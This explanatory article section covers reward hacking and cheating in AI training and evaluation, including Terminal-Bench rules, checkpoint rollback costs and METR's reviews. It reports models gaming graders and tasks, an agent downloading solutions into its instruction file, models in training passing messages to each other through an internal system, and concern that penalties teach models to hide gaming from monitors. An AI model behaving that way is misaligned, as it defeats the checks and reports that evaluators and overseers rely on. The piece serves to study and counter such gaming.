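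Version 4.0 required reruns because an agent that ran out of time has no finished work to regrade. The maintainers fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two of which had public solutions. They gave agents eight hours for every task, after setting the limits high enough that the strongest models rarely ran out of time. An earlier revision, Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, had also corrected time and memory limits that were too tight for valid solutions.

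Reruns can be expensive. Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in its run for the 4.0 leaderboard, and Opus 5 used 6.5 billion. If tokens cost an average of $1 per million, Sonnet 5's run would cost $21,600. Reruns are also impossible if the developer has withdrawn the model.

To regrade a run for cheating, an evaluator needs the full transcript of what the agent did, because a copied fix can look identical to an honest one in the final files. The evaluator also needs a rule for which actions count as cheating. At METR, language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, staff look for others by hand, and several people review the flagged runs before anyone changes a score. A full evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks. Other corrections are easier. In March 2026, METR was able to correct a curve-fitting mistake by recalculating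 from the recorded passes and failures.

### After a training run

A developer who regrades the attempts stored during training can see how wrong each reward was. In the date-sorting example from the opening section, the copied answers and the two real repairs all had a weight of 0.625. With the corrected score, two of the eight attempts pass and the average is 0.25, so the real repairs should have had a weight of 0.75 and the copied answers −0.25.

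The developer can calculate that difference but can't correct the finished model by subtracting it, because the first wrong update changed the model that produced the next set of attempts. With the right scores, the model would have written different programs and learned from those instead.

The cost of going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved before the exploit, depends mainly on how long the exploit went unnoticed. Suppose a training run costs $1 million a day and saves a checkpoint every night. The exploit first earns reward on day 12, and the developer finds it at the end of day 30. Going back to the checkpoint from day 11 means repeating 19 days of training, which costs $19 million and delays the run by almost three weeks. Finding the exploit at the end of day 13 would have cost $2 million. Regrading a sample of attempts every day would be cheap by comparison, and the developer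 could also use the records to tell which checkpoint is safe.

Some training runs are much easier to repeat. Cursor trains its model on how real users respond to it, and a full cycle takes about five hours, according to AI Beat (2026). Reward hacking appeared there too, but going back one cycle would lose only about five hours of training, while going back 50 would lose more than ten days.

Repairing the grader and continuing training costs less than returning to an earlier checkpoint, but it can fail. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes one such case. For more than two months, OpenAI models in training exploited an internal software management system, at first to pass messages to each other. OpenAI discovered this in July 2026, removed their access, fixed the flaws and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system.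 Returning to an earlier checkpoint might have prevented this, though the restored model could also have rediscovered the exploit.

A faulty grader can also affect later models. OpenAI once trained a model with a grader meant to encourage a "nerdy" personality, and the grader happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. The company then used some of the model's answers to train new models, and several of those kept mentioning creatures. In a case like this, the developer has to find and remove the answers that the faulty grader encouraged, not just restore an old checkpoint of one model.

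### Who should face a penalty

Codeforces can disqualify a contestant who attacks the judging system, but the organizers of an AI evaluation have to decide whether the model or the company that submitted it is responsible. Terminal-Bench added this distinction to its leaderboard rules after community members found several improper results. The rules define "reward hacking" as a model exploiting a loophole, and "cheating" as a submitter altering the benchmark or giving the agent information about specific tasks. A run with reward hacking scores zero. A submission with cheating is removed from the leaderboard immediately, and the maintainers decide whether the company may try again.

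Two companies lost their places on the leaderboard. QuantFlow had supplied its agent with the test files, which it called an accident, and the maintainers invited it to resubmit. OpenBlock had stored encrypted solutions inside its agent, OB-1, and later apologised publicly. It had broken the rules before, and being allowed back easily did not prevent this more serious offence. The first time, it had changed the time limits on an earlier version of the benchmark, and said it hadn't known this was forbidden. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) reports that OB-1 went straight back to the top of the leaderboard after OpenBlock submitted new results with the correct limits.

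A third case was harder to classify. ForgeCode's agent starts each task by writing itself a file of instructions, and in several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in that file. The maintainers listed this under cheating but applied the penalty for reward hacking, and set those runs' scores to zero. They did not publish the effect on ForgeCode's total. The company designed the agent to write the file, but the announcement contains no evidence that the company intended the agent to put answers in it.

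Scoring detected cheating as zero is a weak deterrent because an honest failure also scores zero. Suppose a pass scores 1, an agent can't solve a task honestly, and the judge catches 80% of cheating. Cheating then gives the agent a 20% chance of passing a task it would otherwise fail. Detected cheating would have to score below −0.25 for cheating to lower the agent's expected score. However, subtracting points would make the score a worse measure of what the agent can do. A leaderboard could instead publish the rate of detected cheating beside the score and remove submissions whose rate is too high.

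Terminal-Bench runs a judging agent on every passing run to find reward hacking, and submitters must provide the full transcripts. Submitters can appeal the judge's findings, much as contestants can ask for a rejudging. The maintainers also planned to publish the judge so that companies could check their own submissions first. This would help honest companies avoid surprises, but a dishonest one could adjust its agent until the judge no longer detected the cheating.

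METR has less power over developers than a contest organiser has over contestants. It can refuse to endorse a score, but it can't disqualify a model or delay its release. It tested Sol before release under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and METR warns against treating the evaluation as formal oversight.

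A ban does not deter a model unless something in its training or instructions changes its behaviour, and instructions alone are unreliable. Rogero reproduces results from a 2025 METR experiment in which a model gamed a task in 80% of attempts. Adding "Please do not cheat" left the rate at 80%, and asking the model to use only methods the designer probably intended raised it to 95%.

The closest equivalent to a ban is to penalise gaming during training. But the penalty can also teach a model to hide its gaming, particularly if it depends on the model's written reasoning. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had avoided training against that reasoning and that Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

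*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. One way to test this is with impossible tasks like those in ImpossibleBench, where a pass reveals cheating even if the model's reasoning shows no sign of it.
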